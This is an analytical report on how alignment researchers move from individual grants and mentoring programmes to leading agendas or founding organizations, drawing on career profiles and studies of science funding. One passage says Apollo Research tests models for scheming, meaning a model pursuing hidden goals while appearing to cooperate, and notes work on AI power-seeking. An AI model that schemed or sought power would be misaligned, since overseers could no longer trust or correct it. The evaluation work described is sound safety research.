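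AFFINE had 19 mentors, including Kosoy and Linsefors, the former Refine participant, but participants learned mostly from each other. In an app, people marked which topics they were willing to explain, and others could book a session to learn about them. The organizers chose this approach partly because good mentors are scarce, and partly because they thought following a mentor discourages the initiative that future leaders need.

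Participants didn't believe at first that nobody would judge their output. They kept trying to work out what the organizers secretly wanted and produce that. It helped to tell them plainly that they were there for ambitious theory and that nobody expected significant progress in a month. A funder that wants unusual work may need to be equally explicit, because grantees who expect to apply for a renewal have even more reason to guess what the funder likes.

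A month after the AFFINE seminar, participants gave it an average of 9.1 out of 10 when asked if they would recommend it, and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment. On average, they were still in touch with about seven people from it. The organizers published no costs, and they admit they can't measure what they most wanted, which was for people to think freely without worrying about output.

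High ratings don't show that a programme produces new agendas. Refine's participants all recommended it highly too, but Shimi counted no successes. AFFINE's organizers plan another seminar as early as the end of 2026 and a fellowship for longer-term thinking. The fellowship would be the better test, since the seminar lasts only one month and Refine's critics thought even three months was too short.

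### Apprenticeship or years without supervision

These programmes reflect a disagreement about how people learn to do original research. Gleave wrote in 2020 that every successful method he had seen involved some form of apprenticeship, such as a PhD, a residency, or a place on a team of more experienced researchers. He thought senior people could use their time more efficiently, for example by having junior staff help each other, but doubted this would more than double how fast a field could grow.

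Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS and also makes grants through Manifund, took a similar view of a proposal to give talented young researchers stipends for one to three years with no questions asked. Even if he had much more money to give away, he wasn't sure this would be right for people who lacked mentorship, useful feedback, a support system and, where necessary, access to the most capable AI models. He thought funding a motivated young person for three years with little evaluation sounded a lot like an exploratory PhD, and he offered to consider funding some. A student with a hands-off supervisor might get three to five years of fairly secure funding, enough to try two or more risky agendas. He thought guaranteeing the money in advance would ease the worry about steering students towards safe topics.

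Two critics disagreed that a PhD would leave people free to do this. One argued that a student could use that freedom only by ignoring the opinions of everyone nearby, including the supervisor and the funder, and that academics have an incentive to exaggerate their openness to unusual work when it brings in a funded student. This critic knew something about roughly a dozen professors on one list of potential supervisors, and thought only one or two of them would happily support truly exploratory research. The critic also objected to a PhD fellowship that asked applicants for a technical specification of their research, because the purpose was to find approaches that nobody could specify yet.

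The second critic was a little more generous about the professors, and would recommend three or four of them if they agreed in advance to the exploratory goal and little or no pressure to publish. But the critic thought machine learning departments mostly surround students with people solving smaller problems, and reward publishing experiments over investigating what lies behind them. Such a PhD could make sense for a student who needs a stable income, but the critic thought it made no sense for a funder that wants new approaches. The first critic wanted funders to tell grantees explicitly that journals, conferences and professors could not judge whether they had succeeded.

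Gleave and Kidd both help run organizations that provide the support they consider necessary. Their views suit those organizations, but their experience also gives them good reason for those views. The critics have no comparable track record because few people have had long, unsupervised funding from the start.

Who is right depends on what a mentor passes on. Some research skills are fairly general, such as noticing that an argument fails, choosing a small first test, or giving up on an idea. Someone could learn these from a mentor whose agenda is wrong and use them on a different one. A mentor's sense of which problems look promising depends much more on the mentor's own way of seeing the problem. If people mostly learn the general skills, Gleave is right even about those who will one day start new agendas, but if they mostly learn the mentor's sense of what is promising, the critics are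 right that apprenticeship reproduces existing agendas.

Refine is slight evidence against the critics, since Shimi removed mentors with their own agendas and still saw no radically new directions. But Refine gave participants three months with an active generalist mentor, which is very different from working alone for three years. MATS alumni have founded startups, which shows that people can leave their mentors and run an organization, but their agendas may still resemble their mentors'. After its 2025 interviews, MATS acknowledged that producing people who set agendas might be more valuable than producing people to work on existing ones, even though organizations currently want to hire the latter.

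A randomized trial could test whether mentorship helps independent researchers set agendas. A funder could give two-year stipends to people it considered equally promising, assign mentors to a random half, and leave the rest unsupervised. After five years, it would count how many in each group had set a research direction that others worked on. If the true rates were 5% without a mentor and 15% with one, the trial would need about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $60,000 a year each, the stipends would cost about $34 million, nearly as much as the LTFF's total grants. No funder is likely to pay that much for results that wouldn't arrive until the 2030s.

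The claim that mentors draw people into the mentors' own agendas is much easier to check. MATS could take alumni from 2022 and 2023 who now choose their own research, independently or as founders, and ask expert readers to guess each person's mentor, first from the person's recent papers and then from what they wrote when applying. If the readers guessed much better from the recent papers, the mentors' influence would have lasted. If they guessed equally well from both, people had probably chosen mentors who already thought as they did.

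## From one person's project to an agenda or a group

Public records are detailed enough to trace eight people from their first grant or programme to what they went on to lead. John Wentworth, Steven Byrnes, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Turner each developed a research direction without building a large group. Adam Shimi ran the incubator Refine. Marius Hobbhahn, Jesse Hoogland and Jessica Rumbelow founded organizations. All eight are easy to find because their projects grew, so their careers can show how a project becomes an agenda or a group, but not how often.

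Six of them had individual grants:

| Person | Before the grant | Earliest grant on record | Outside help around that time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | Data scientist | $30,000, November 2019 | A summer programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | A theory of natural abstraction |
| Byrnes | Industry job, with alignment as a hobby | From a funder other than the LTFF, after June 2020 | Advice that came with an LTFF rejection | Work on the safety of brain-like AI |
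| Kosoy | Already pursuing her agenda | $100,000 over two years, in the LTFF's 2023 list | MIRI paid the other half of her stipend | The learning-theoretic agenda |
| Turner | PhD student in computer science | $30,000, April 2019 | A collaboration with DeepMind's safety team | Impact measures, then shard theory |
| Shimi | PhD in distributed computing | $60,000, early 2021 | About an hour a week with a MIRI researcher | Refine |
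| Hobbhahn | PhD student in machine learning | $30,103, July 2022 | AI Safety Camp and MATS | Apollo Research |

Only Byrnes seems to have got his first grant without a university, an institute or a regular collaborator behind him. The others were less isolated than the term "independent researcher" suggests. Habryka (2019) wrote up four grants for independent alignment research in the round that funded Wentworth, and all four recipients had somebody in the field who could vouch for them. Vojtěch Kovařík had just finished an internship at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, Daniel Demski had been to MIRI's summer programme twice, and Joe Collman planned to work under the guidance of David Krueger, an established researcher. Wentworth had recently attended MIRI's programme too.

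### Wentworth and natural abstractions

Wentworth never went to graduate school, though he says his undergraduate courses looked a lot like a PhD programme's. He left his job in late 2018 and tried a few things before settling on alignment. At the MIRI programme he proposed research directions that excited the researchers there. According to Habryka, a main reason for the grant was that several top researchers had engaged seriously with the ideas Wentworth was posting online.

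In 2021 Wentworth applied again, asking the Long-Term Future Fund for $35,000, and four of the fund's six managers gave the application the highest possible score. Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher and guest manager that round, wrote in the fund's report that he would have supported Wentworth even without finding the project exciting. Hubinger thought people who had shown they could do good work should get a sort of tenure, so that they felt free to follow ideas that others doubted.

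Wentworth's central idea is that some concepts fit the world so well that very different minds will arrive at them. His standard example is a box of gas. The molecules collide chaotically, so a small uncertainty about their motion soon grows until the details can't be predicted. After a short time, only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume help anyone predict what the gas will do, whether the observer is a human, an alien or an AI system. If many human concepts are natural in this way, researchers could look for them inside an AI system, use them to specify what they want, and reuse the specification for a more powerful successor.

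The mathematical version concerns latent variables, quantities that a model uses internally but doesn't observe directly. Divide the observations into chunks $X_1, \dots, X_n$, such as separate regions of the gas. In the exact case, a latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid \Lambda), \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_{-i}) = 0 \ \text{ for every } i$$

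Here $X_{-i}$ means all the chunks except the $i$-th, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first condition, mediation, requires that anyone who knows $\Lambda$ learns nothing about one chunk from another. The second, redundancy, requires that $\Lambda$ can be worked out exactly after dropping any one chunk. Temperature roughly meets both, since distant regions of a gas are independent given the temperature, and a thermometer gives about the same reading in any of them.

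In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents who make the same predictions about the world using different internal concepts. They show that the natural latent conditions guarantee that one agent's concept can be expressed in terms of the other's, and that no weaker conditions guarantee this without further assumptions.

The main step is short when there are only two chunks. Suppose the chunks are independent given the second agent's concept $\Lambda'$. Redundancy means that $\Lambda$ is a function of each chunk alone, so $\Lambda = f(X_1) = g(X_2)$. Given $\Lambda'$, then, $f(X_1)$ and $g(X_2)$ are independent. Since both equal $\Lambda$, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant, $\Lambda'$ determines $\Lambda$.

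Habryka tested the idea in *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, a written conversation that began when he was assessing another of Wentworth's LTFF applications. Wentworth imagined a medieval thinker who believed that all oaks shared a mysterious essence. If that essence explained everything oaks have in common, it would have to include their shared genome, although nobody then knew about genes.

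Habryka asked what would happen if Wentworth carved his social security number into two oaks. The number would survive the removal of any one tree, so it would seem to be part of what makes an oak an oak. Wentworth replied that a stricter condition, requiring information to survive the removal of more than one tree, would exclude the number. He added that if he carved it into enough oaks, it would become part of the natural concept.

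### Who builds on Wentworth's work

David Lorell is Wentworth's regular co-author. Adragna, a fellow in Dovetail's agent foundations fellowship, has worked on a gap in the theory of natural latents. A collection of dogs has a natural latent for "dog", but every subset also has shared features of its own, so the number of candidate latents grows enormously. The theory needs a further assumption to predict which candidates an AI system will learn.

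Wentworth told Habryka that almost no one had usefully built on his technical work, and that fewer than half a dozen people had usefully pointed out technical problems in it. Habryka thought six was a decent number, and wasn't sure that quantum mechanics had needed more in its early development. Wentworth also worried that his results would be most dangerous to share when they were most useful. He wanted to build some rough products based on the theory, hoping to learn more from them about whether it worked than he had from other people's comments.

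Wentworth would need two people who had each worked on his problems for at least a year to count as setting a direction under the rule for the 2019 grantees. Lorell probably qualifies, but participants in a one-winter fellowship do not. On this evidence, Wentworth falls slightly short, though he is among the fund's most admired grantees. The threshold may be too strict for conceptual work, but a reader who relied on his reputation would have expected many more collaborators.

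Opinions of the theory also differ. A reviewer who had studied it thought Wentworth had fine intuitions and a vision for solving the whole problem, but found his technical ideas oversold and underwhelming on close inspection. In the post presenting *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that would have let them use a cleaner version of the theory without losing generality, but later added that the proof had a fatal flaw.

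In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth called natural latents a first foothold and said that he and Lorell were now looking for the next one. The theory identifies which information a good high-level description must contain, but it explains much less about how to represent that information or what laws connect the variables. Researchers understand even less about how a trained neural network stores the structure of its environment.

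One commenter on that post, who said they hadn't followed the work closely since mid-2024, objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on having a humanlike mind, in which case an AI system wouldn't find them natural. The commenter also thought Wentworth was jumping from a few examples to a general theory, and should first study particular words and concepts in detail. The first objection matters more for alignment, because the theory would be of limited use if it covered gases and trees but left out the things people care about most.

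### Byrnes, Kosoy and Turner

At first, Byrnes hoped only that he might eventually write helpful comments on other people's posts. He had a full-time job and children, and alignment was his fourth intense internet hobby. He found it easier to study a subject when he had a use for it, so he started by preparing a talk that introduced the field to newcomers. In June 2020 he began looking for funding to work on alignment full-time. He had ruled out joining an organization because he didn't want to move to another city.

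In his advice to newcomers, Wentworth assumed they weren't aiming for minor contributions. Byrnes told people who would never describe themselves as aiming for a major contribution not to be put off by this. He also thought that people should have a good model of the field before applying for a full-time grant, but that they didn't need that model to start learning.

By May 2022 Byrnes had published a 15-part introduction to the safety of "brain-like" AI, meaning AI that learns and forms goals in roughly the way a human brain does. He thinks that much of the brain learns from scratch, while a smaller part supplies inborn drives such as hunger and social instincts. If someone could build a brain-like AI system, alignment researchers would need to work out which drives to give it so that it comes to care about people. Wentworth's critic mentioned this agenda as an exception to the problem with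 love and humour, because an AI system with a human-like mind might find those concepts natural. Other people clearly use Byrnes's framing in their arguments, but sustained research on his problems would be stronger evidence of leadership.

Kosoy's agenda is the most mathematical of the four. Learning theorists prove results about how much data a system needs before its predictions become reliable. Kosoy wants similar guarantees for agents that act in the world, including agents whose picture of the world is incomplete, and for systems that have to learn what their users want. New researchers would need to know a lot of mathematics to join in. Habryka could not find anyone who could explain the agenda in simple terms, which suggests that it attracts new researchers slowly, whatever its merits. Kosoy has had some contact with newcomers through programmes, having agreed to judge work at Refine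 and later mentored at AFFINE.

Turner taught himself mathematics from textbooks, reviewed them on LessWrong, and asked readers what to study next. Habryka was impressed that Turner had started on research problems long before finishing the recommended background reading.

Turner's first idea concerned side effects. A robot that fetches coffee shouldn't break a vase on the way, but nobody can list everything it should leave alone. Turner proposed penalizing an AI system for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals, instead of measuring physical changes directly. The LTFF's September 2020 grant paid him to study when and why AI designs seek power, which is closely related to side effects because a system that gains power can achieve many more goals. He later turned to shard theory, the idea that training gives a system many separate influences on its decisions, each active in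 particular situations, rather than one overall goal.

Habryka doubted the first direction from the start. He recommended the 2019 grant, or at least one that large, only because other researchers he trusted were excited about it. By the following year he was more open to the approach. He particularly valued the effort Turner put into explaining his ideas, since few people can use results that are poorly explained.

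Turner had also helped other promising researchers get started, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's 2021 report. In 2023 he shared a team grant, and several people worked on shard theory at Lightcone's office in Berkeley. There is better evidence that others took up his research direction than there is for Wentworth, Byrnes or Kosoy, although Turner changed his subject more often than they did.

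### Hobbhahn and Apollo Research

Hobbhahn is the clearest example of someone moving from an individual grant to heading a group. He took bachelor's degrees in computer science and cognitive science at Tübingen, then a master's and a PhD in machine learning, according to Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus*. During the PhD, he won $30,103 from the LTFF for nine months of independent research on AI safety. ARM Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn*, a profile from a newer fund run by the same grantmakers, mentions his Alignment Forum posts and his place in a selective German scholarship programme. Like Turner, he was enrolled at a university, so he wasn't strictly independent.

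Hobbhahn did a lot in a short time. He lists AI Safety Camp, where the researcher Beth Barnes supervised his project, and a grant from Emergent Ventures, which funds individuals in many fields. He also founded a scheme that put newcomers in touch with senior AI safety researchers, worked on AI forecasting at the research organization Epoch, and mentored seven students through a programme at UC Berkeley in 2023.

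In the winter of 2022–23 he joined MATS, with Hubinger as his mentor. That cohort had 58 scholars and 17 mentors, and spent six weeks online and then two months in Berkeley. MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn* quotes him as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He explained that founders need to know and trust each other, and that it is hard to find people with similar agendas whom you enjoy working with. At MATS he could get to know people and watch their research progress before anyone had to commit.

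Apollo tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, especially scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. In June 2023, eleven months after the LTFF's award, Open Philanthropy gave Apollo $1,535,480 for startup costs, about 51 times Hobbhahn's LTFF grant. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records another $2,178,700 later. When Prospect's *Can we make AI safe* profiled Hobbhahn, he was 27 and Apollo worked from a shared office in Whitechapel, east London.

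Hobbhahn is still Apollo's chief executive, and according to MATS he also leads the team that designs its tests. Companies have included Apollo's results in the system cards (safety reports released with a model) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, among others, according to Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*. Apollo also sells software that monitors AI coding agents. Hobbhahn now mentors for MATS, and on Manifund he offers $1,000 to $10,000 to small independent projects by people at the stage he was at in 2022.

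### Timaeus and Leap Laboratories

Jesse Hoogland was in the same MATS cohort as Hobbhahn and later founded Timaeus. The documented part of his path was a mentoring programme, so his career is better evidence about mentoring than about individual grants.

MATS credits him with developing developmental interpretability, an agenda that studies how structures form inside a neural network during training. It draws on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how the geometry of a network's possible solutions affects which one it learns. Open Philanthropy gave Timaeus $1,557,000 in two grants for its running costs, nearly the same amount Apollo received to start up.

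Wentworth's 2025 plan also relies on singular learning theory or something like it. A commenter replied that the basic theory describes an idealized learner that compares every possible solution, whereas real networks improve by small local steps. If a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all of them are in place, a local method would need on the order of $e^{1000c}$ steps to find it, where $c$ depends on the method. If the network can learn the parts in useful chunks of at most 50, it would need only about $e^{50c}$. The commenter hadn't worked this out properly or tested it. If it is right, the order in which a network learns things matters enormously, which is close to the subject of developmental interpretability.

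ARM Fund's *Grants* confirms that the LTFF gave Jessica Rumbelow $195,000 as seed funding for Leap Laboratories, not as a stipend for working alone. Evidently, some founders can get money from the fund without first being independent researchers. Her case provides no evidence that a period of independent work helps, and counting her among grantees who later founded groups would inflate their number.

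### How a project becomes something others can join

All of these people except perhaps Rumbelow wrote an account of a problem and a method that strangers could read. Byrnes wrote a 15-part introduction, Turner wrote a long illustrated series, and Wentworth wrote a yearly statement of his plan. Shimi reviewed other people's work on what it means for an AI system to have a goal. Gleave cited that review as a reason for the grant, partly because neither universities nor AI companies reward people much for summarizing a field well. A newcomer without a theory of their own could also start with a review.

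These researchers usually found a first collaborator next, or already had one. Shimi had worked with Hubinger for months before his grant began, and Gleave counted their weekly conversation as a source of accountability. Turner worked with DeepMind's safety team, and Wentworth worked with Lorell. The grant itself did not provide the collaborator in any of these cases. Hobbhahn's account suggests that a programme is a good place to find one because people can see how somebody works over several months without having to commit to anything.

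Wentworth and Hobbhahn then went in different directions. Three of Wentworth's known LTFF grants add up to $115,000, enough to fund one researcher for a year or two. Apollo and Timaeus each raised over $1.5 million, which pays for a staff. The difference probably depends less on the quality of the ideas than on how easily the work can be divided. A team that tests AI models can give one person the tests for deception and another the tests for sabotage, and both will know when they have finished. Wentworth calls his current problem wide open and very exploratory, which makes it hard to define tasks that he could delegate.

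Outside demand also matters. AI companies and governments want to know whether a model is dangerous before they release or use it. Apollo, for example, had partnered with the British government's AI task force, according to the ARM Fund's profile of Hobbhahn. No company is waiting for a theory of abstraction in the same way. A grantee who wants to head a group therefore has some reason to choose a problem that can be divided into parts and whose results others would use. But if everybody did so, the field would lose the kind of work that Wentworth thought independent researchers were best placed to do.

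Hiring staff with a large grant also requires an organization that can sign contracts and run a payroll, whereas one person can receive a stipend as self-employed income. Even a lone researcher may want such an organization. Shimi worked through a French non-profit that handled his taxes and paperwork and gave him an employment contract, which in France makes it much easier to rent a flat or get a loan. In the United States, Theiss Research offers independent researchers similar help with managing grants. The Ronin Institute gives them an affiliation and some contact with each other.

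### What working alone teaches, and what it leaves out

Researchers on individual grants get plenty of practice at choosing problems, because nobody else will do it for them. They also learn to write clearly for people who don't share their assumptions, because their income and feedback depend on it. Most learn to ask for money too, but an application that takes a day to write and goes to managers who have already read their posts is limited preparation for raising $1.5 million with a budget and a hiring plan.

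Working alone doesn't teach anyone to choose between job applicants, notice that a colleague is stuck, or hand over an interesting problem without interfering. The eight people dealt with this in different ways.

Hobbhahn practised on a small scale first. He organized people without managing them in his scheme for matching newcomers with senior researchers, and he gained some experience of supervision with the seven students at about the time he was starting Apollo. If the supervision had gone badly, the result would have been a few disappointing student projects. Turner started more gradually, helping individual researchers before he shared a grant with a team.

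Shimi learned by running Refine, which was hosted by Conjecture, itself a new company. Many of the mistakes he later identified were about recruiting and directing people, and the LTFF couldn't have foreseen them from his record as a researcher.

Rumbelow met her first full-time research hire at a shared office, where she could presumably see candidates at work before making an offer. Hoogland's MATS cohort ran its own study groups and weekly short talks, which gave its members a little practice at getting other people to spend time on a subject. Wentworth has mostly avoided managing people by working with one long-term colleague, and Byrnes and Kosoy have pursued their agendas without needing to become managers.

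A grantee who hopes to found something could follow Hobbhahn's order with little extra work. Supervising two or three students through an existing programme takes a few hours a week and can happen during the grant. It also tests the agenda. If a student can't find a piece of it to work on after a month, the agenda isn't ready for employees.

### The argument over founders

In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS argued that AI safety gives researchers and prolific writers more status than people who build organizations, and often better pay and better access to offices and advisers. He thinks this leads talented people who might have founded something to become researchers or go elsewhere. He admitted that many of his claims lacked strong support and that, as a founder himself, he had a conflict of interest.

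Kidd's main argument was that the field was growing too slowly. Applications from people who wanted to mentor at MATS were rising by 50% a year, and applications from would-be participants were rising even faster, but the number of working researchers was rising by only 25%. At that rate, a field grows about sixfold in eight years. Kidd wanted it to grow between 10 and 100 times over the same period, which would take annual growth of about 33% to 78%. He thought the main constraint was a shortage of new organizations and training programmes.

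He also suspected that worrying about AI and founding organizations call for different temperaments. The people most alert to the risks tend to be sceptical, cautious and fond of theory, while founders have to persuade investors and launch things before they are ready. He thought funders had reinforced this caution by sometimes deliberately slowing the growth of young organizations. He wanted podcasts and career advisers to pay more attention to founders, and funders to explicitly invite proposals for new organizations.

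The most detailed reply came from a critic who had selected grantees at the LTFF. The critic agreed that many more people should found organizations but found Kidd's arguments weak, since anyone who only wanted the field to grow could join a large existing organization and help it hire. The critic thought the best organizations came from people who also wrote a lot and developed a good understanding of the problem while running them, but said even this wasn't a great predictor because results in the field vary so much.

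The critic cared about writing because the founder of a safety organization needs their own way to tell whether the work matters. A company that makes something useless eventually runs out of customers, but a safety organization can keep going for years if funders like it. The critic expected young founders who couldn't judge this for themselves to end up building training environments that AI companies would buy and that would probably do more harm than good.

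Kidd answered that founders should test their ideas thoroughly with others, but didn't have to publish research or write on forums to do so. He accepted that the founder of a research organization should often lead its papers. He knew of only two companies from the AI safety field that sold training environments, compared with about 150 organizations that promoted safety. The critic replied that many more such companies would probably appear, because training environments had only recently become profitable.

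Others in the discussion worried about founders' lack of experience. One researcher recommended spending some time in the field before founding an organization, because founders constantly make difficult judgements, have no mentor to defer to, and may get no clear sign when they are wrong. The researcher struggled to think of a successful organization without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Someone asked whether Apollo had one when it started. Hobbhahn was then finishing his doctorate and had done a lot of AI safety work in a short time, so Apollo may well be a counterexample, depending on how experienced his co-founders were.

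The eight careers can't show whether writing makes people better founders. Hobbhahn wrote a good deal before he founded Apollo, as the critic would predict, but the LTFF also counted that writing in his favour when it chose him. If a fund selects people partly for their posts, the founders it supports will naturally have written some. A better test would compare founders who wrote little with founders who wrote a lot, including those whose organizations failed.

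Kidd and his critic disagree less about research organizations than about training programmes and other groups that support researchers. Both expect the founder of a research organization to do serious intellectual work, and a period on an individual grant is a reasonable way to show that someone can do it. For support groups, Kidd thinks organizing ability matters more, while the critic thought MATS's biggest problem was that almost nobody on its staff did the kind of research it taught.

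The critic was also much more pessimistic about several of the newer organizations that Kidd admired, including Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Transluce, a research group. The critic offered Kidd a bet on how these organizations would turn out after five years, with a small panel of people they both trusted as judges.

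## Whether the grant made the difference

Most of the grantees who became well known, including Turner and Wentworth, had shown promise before anyone paid them. Their later success is equally consistent with grants producing leaders and with fund managers being good at spotting people who would have led anyway.

### How selection can look like an effect

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a fund. A hundred of them are unusually capable and have a 20% chance of eventually leading an agenda, while the other 900 have a 2% chance. The managers can partly tell them apart, so of their 100 grants, 60 go to the unusually capable applicants and 40 to the rest. If the money makes no difference, about 13% of the grantees will still become leaders, compared with about 3% of the people the fund rejected. A fund whose grants had no effect could therefore truthfully report that its grantees were over four times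 as likely to lead an agenda as the applicants it rejected.

Real funds probably select at least this strongly, since they usually approve applicants based on references and earlier work. Failures are also harder to find than successes, so a list compiled from public records makes the grantees look even better.

Some grants may have changed when a person began leading an agenda, but not whether they did. If a researcher would otherwise have saved up for another year and then started the same project, the grant gained them a year. That may be worth paying for, but someone counting leaders would have to credit the grant with either the whole career or nothing.

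Managers do think about what applicants would otherwise do. Bergal and colleagues describe Linchuan Zhang's first substantive investigation for the LTFF, which concerned a $200,000 grant to three people building the forecasting platform Manifold Markets. He recommended the grant partly because it would move three very good engineers into work he thought mattered, when they might otherwise have earned money to donate or done something less useful. By June 2023 the team was doing at least as well as he had expected, but he was less sure how much the grant was worth because money had become scarcer and the same $200,000 could have done more elsewhere.

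### Applicants on either side of the funding line

Science funders have had the same problem for much longer, and economists and sociologists have found a partial solution, called a regression discontinuity design. If a funder ranks applicants and funds everyone above a cutoff, the people just above and just below it should be nearly identical, because small differences in reviewers' scores are mostly noise. Any large difference in their later careers is then probably due to the grant.

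Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, applied it to a Dutch programme that gives €250,000 to researchers who have recently finished a PhD. The "Matthew effect" is the tendency of early success to bring more success. The programme suited the method because it funded strictly by score. The researchers compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked applicants who missed out:

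| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had also received about €180,000 more in later grants. The chance of winning a mid-career grant jumped at the funding line but didn't differ significantly between other neighbouring ranks, which is good evidence that the jump came from the award and not from ability.

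Part of the gap arose because people who had narrowly lost stopped applying, even though they hadn't left academia or moved abroad. Among those who did apply for a mid-career grant, about 44% of narrow winners and 25% of narrow losers succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of all narrow losers would have won, so lower application rates explain roughly 5 of the 16 percentage points. If we use the winners' success rate instead, they explain about 8 points.

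The grant didn't detectably improve the research. Winners had more publications and citations than losers, but they had been ahead by the same amount before the competition, and neither measure jumped at the funding cutoff. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports a similar pattern in the United Kingdom, where winners later raised more research income but did no better on other academic measures overall. The exception was women, whose citations and influence in their field improved more if they had won.

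*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found no effect on articles or citations in Russian medicine. It found a small benefit when the Russian data were combined with studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark, but attributed this to researchers who were already publishing a lot and continued to develop. A list of successful alignment grantees could be misleading for the same reason, since it may include people who were already doing well before the grant.

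The Dutch effect may also be unusually large. Researchers have since repeated the comparison on 109,624 applications to 14 programmes at six funders in Europe and North America. Among all applicants, 26% of those who won early funding also won later funding, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Among those close to the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%. So only 2 or 3 points of the 11-point gap seemed to come from the grant, and the rest from differences between the applicants. Even that small effect was uncertain, with roughly a 9% chance that the true effect was zero or negative.

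Results varied a lot between funders. In Luxembourg, 46% of narrow winners got later funding, compared with 14% of narrow losers. At Canada's main funder of health research, 38% of narrow winners and 50% of narrow losers did, though the difference could be chance. The Canadian funder offers some highly ranked but unsuccessful applicants a smaller grant while they improve their proposals, and the researchers thought this might be one reason losing did so little harm there.

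### Do near misses make people stronger?

A well-known American study, *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019), seems to point the other way. It compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won the standard research grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 623 who narrowly missed it. A near miss raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system for good by more than 10 percentage points. But among those who stayed, the near-miss group did better over the next five years, with 16.1% of its papers among the most cited in their field, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners.

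Wang and colleagues concluded that failure had probably improved the near misses who persisted. The near misses might have been ahead only because weaker researchers gave up after a rejection, so Wang and colleagues removed the worst-performing winners until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near misses were still ahead of the remaining winners.

The larger replication casts doubt on this. It found the same pattern among applicants who came back for a second grant, with narrow losers' papers getting 6.35 times the average citations for their field and year and narrow winners' getting 3.90 times. But the difference disappeared when the researchers followed everyone near the funding cutoff, including people who never reapplied. They suggest that losers reapply mostly when their work is going well, while winners reapply regardless. Removing the weakest winners can't fully correct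 for that. In a simulation where funding had no effect on anybody's work, this behaviour alone made the losers look better.

Readers could make the same mistake about Byrnes's career. The advice that came with his LTFF rejection may have helped him. But people know his story because he carried on, and nobody has collected the stories of applicants who got similar advice and stopped.

### Long funding that tolerates failure

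These studies compare a grant with no grant. A funder also has to decide what kind of grant to give. Most individual alignment grants are short, and renewal depends on progress.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared two ways of funding life scientists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appoints people for several years at a time, lets them change direction, and reviews them leniently the first time. NIH grants have shorter cycles, require a detailed plan, and are hard to renew after a failure. They had no funding cutoff to use, so they matched 73 HHMI investigators with scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, giving more weight to those whose records most resembled the HHMI group's. They compared how each group's output changed over time.

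The comparison suggested that HHMI investigators published about 39% more papers than they would have without HHMI funding, and about 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published more unsuccessful papers and moved into new topics more often. This is what one would expect if secure funding encourages people to take risks.

Matching is weaker evidence than a funding line because it can only account for differences researchers can measure. HHMI's selectors may have seen promise in a scientist's next idea before it showed in publications. An HHMI appointment also brings prestige and resources, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of patient funding.

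### What carries over to people without an institution

The biggest difference is what happens after a rejection. A Dutch researcher who missed the grant usually stayed in academia and kept publishing, which may be why winning did so little for measurable output. An alignment researcher with no employer may have to stop doing research. Bussmann signed up to deliver food after his rejection, and Möhn left the field after his. A grant should therefore affect the output of people in their position more than the academic studies suggest.

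A grant may not make a researcher more likely to lead an alignment agenda. A rejected applicant might take a job at an AI safety organization, learn to manage people there, and found a group three years later. If the grant would have kept that person working alone, it could have reduced their chance of leading. Habryka has a similar worry that independent research is a trap for some people. Studies of academics can't settle the question because their applicants were mostly choosing between two versions of the same job.

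The finding about persistence probably applies better to independent researchers. If applicants with a university post become less willing to apply again after narrowly missing a grant, those with no other income have more reason to give up. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which would cost a funder almost nothing. A short note from an alignment fund might keep some good applicants in the field, though encouraging everyone would waste the time of those with little chance.

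The professorship result looks closest to leading an agenda, since a professor usually heads a group. But universities have a limited number of professorships, so a narrow winner who gets one may have beaten a narrow loser to it. In that case, the grants changed who led without adding any leaders. Some of this displacement could also happen with new alignment groups because, although they don't need a vacancy, they need money from the same few donors.

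The HHMI comparison is most relevant to people like Kosoy and Wentworth, who had a track record before they got longer or repeated support. It fits Hubinger's argument that such people should have something like tenure. It is much weaker evidence for newcomers, because HHMI chose scientists who had already done excellent work. Its tolerance of failure might be wasted on someone who isn't suited to research. Bailey found out within two weeks that his project was wrong for him, and a five-year grant would have made it harder for him to leave.

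### What an extra leader costs

Nobody knows what share of grantees go on to lead an agenda, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose each person gets one grant of $43,000, the LTFF's lifetime average. The fund would spend $860,000 per leader if 1 in 20 grantees went on to lead an agenda, and $215,000 if 1 in 5 did.

Those figures credit the fund with every leader it paid. To count only the leaders who wouldn't have existed otherwise, let $c$ be the average size of a grant, $g$ the average number of grants per person, $p$ the share of grantees who lead, and $a$ the share of those leaders who would have led anyway. Then

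$$\text{cost per extra leader} = \frac{g\,c}{p\,(1-a)}$$

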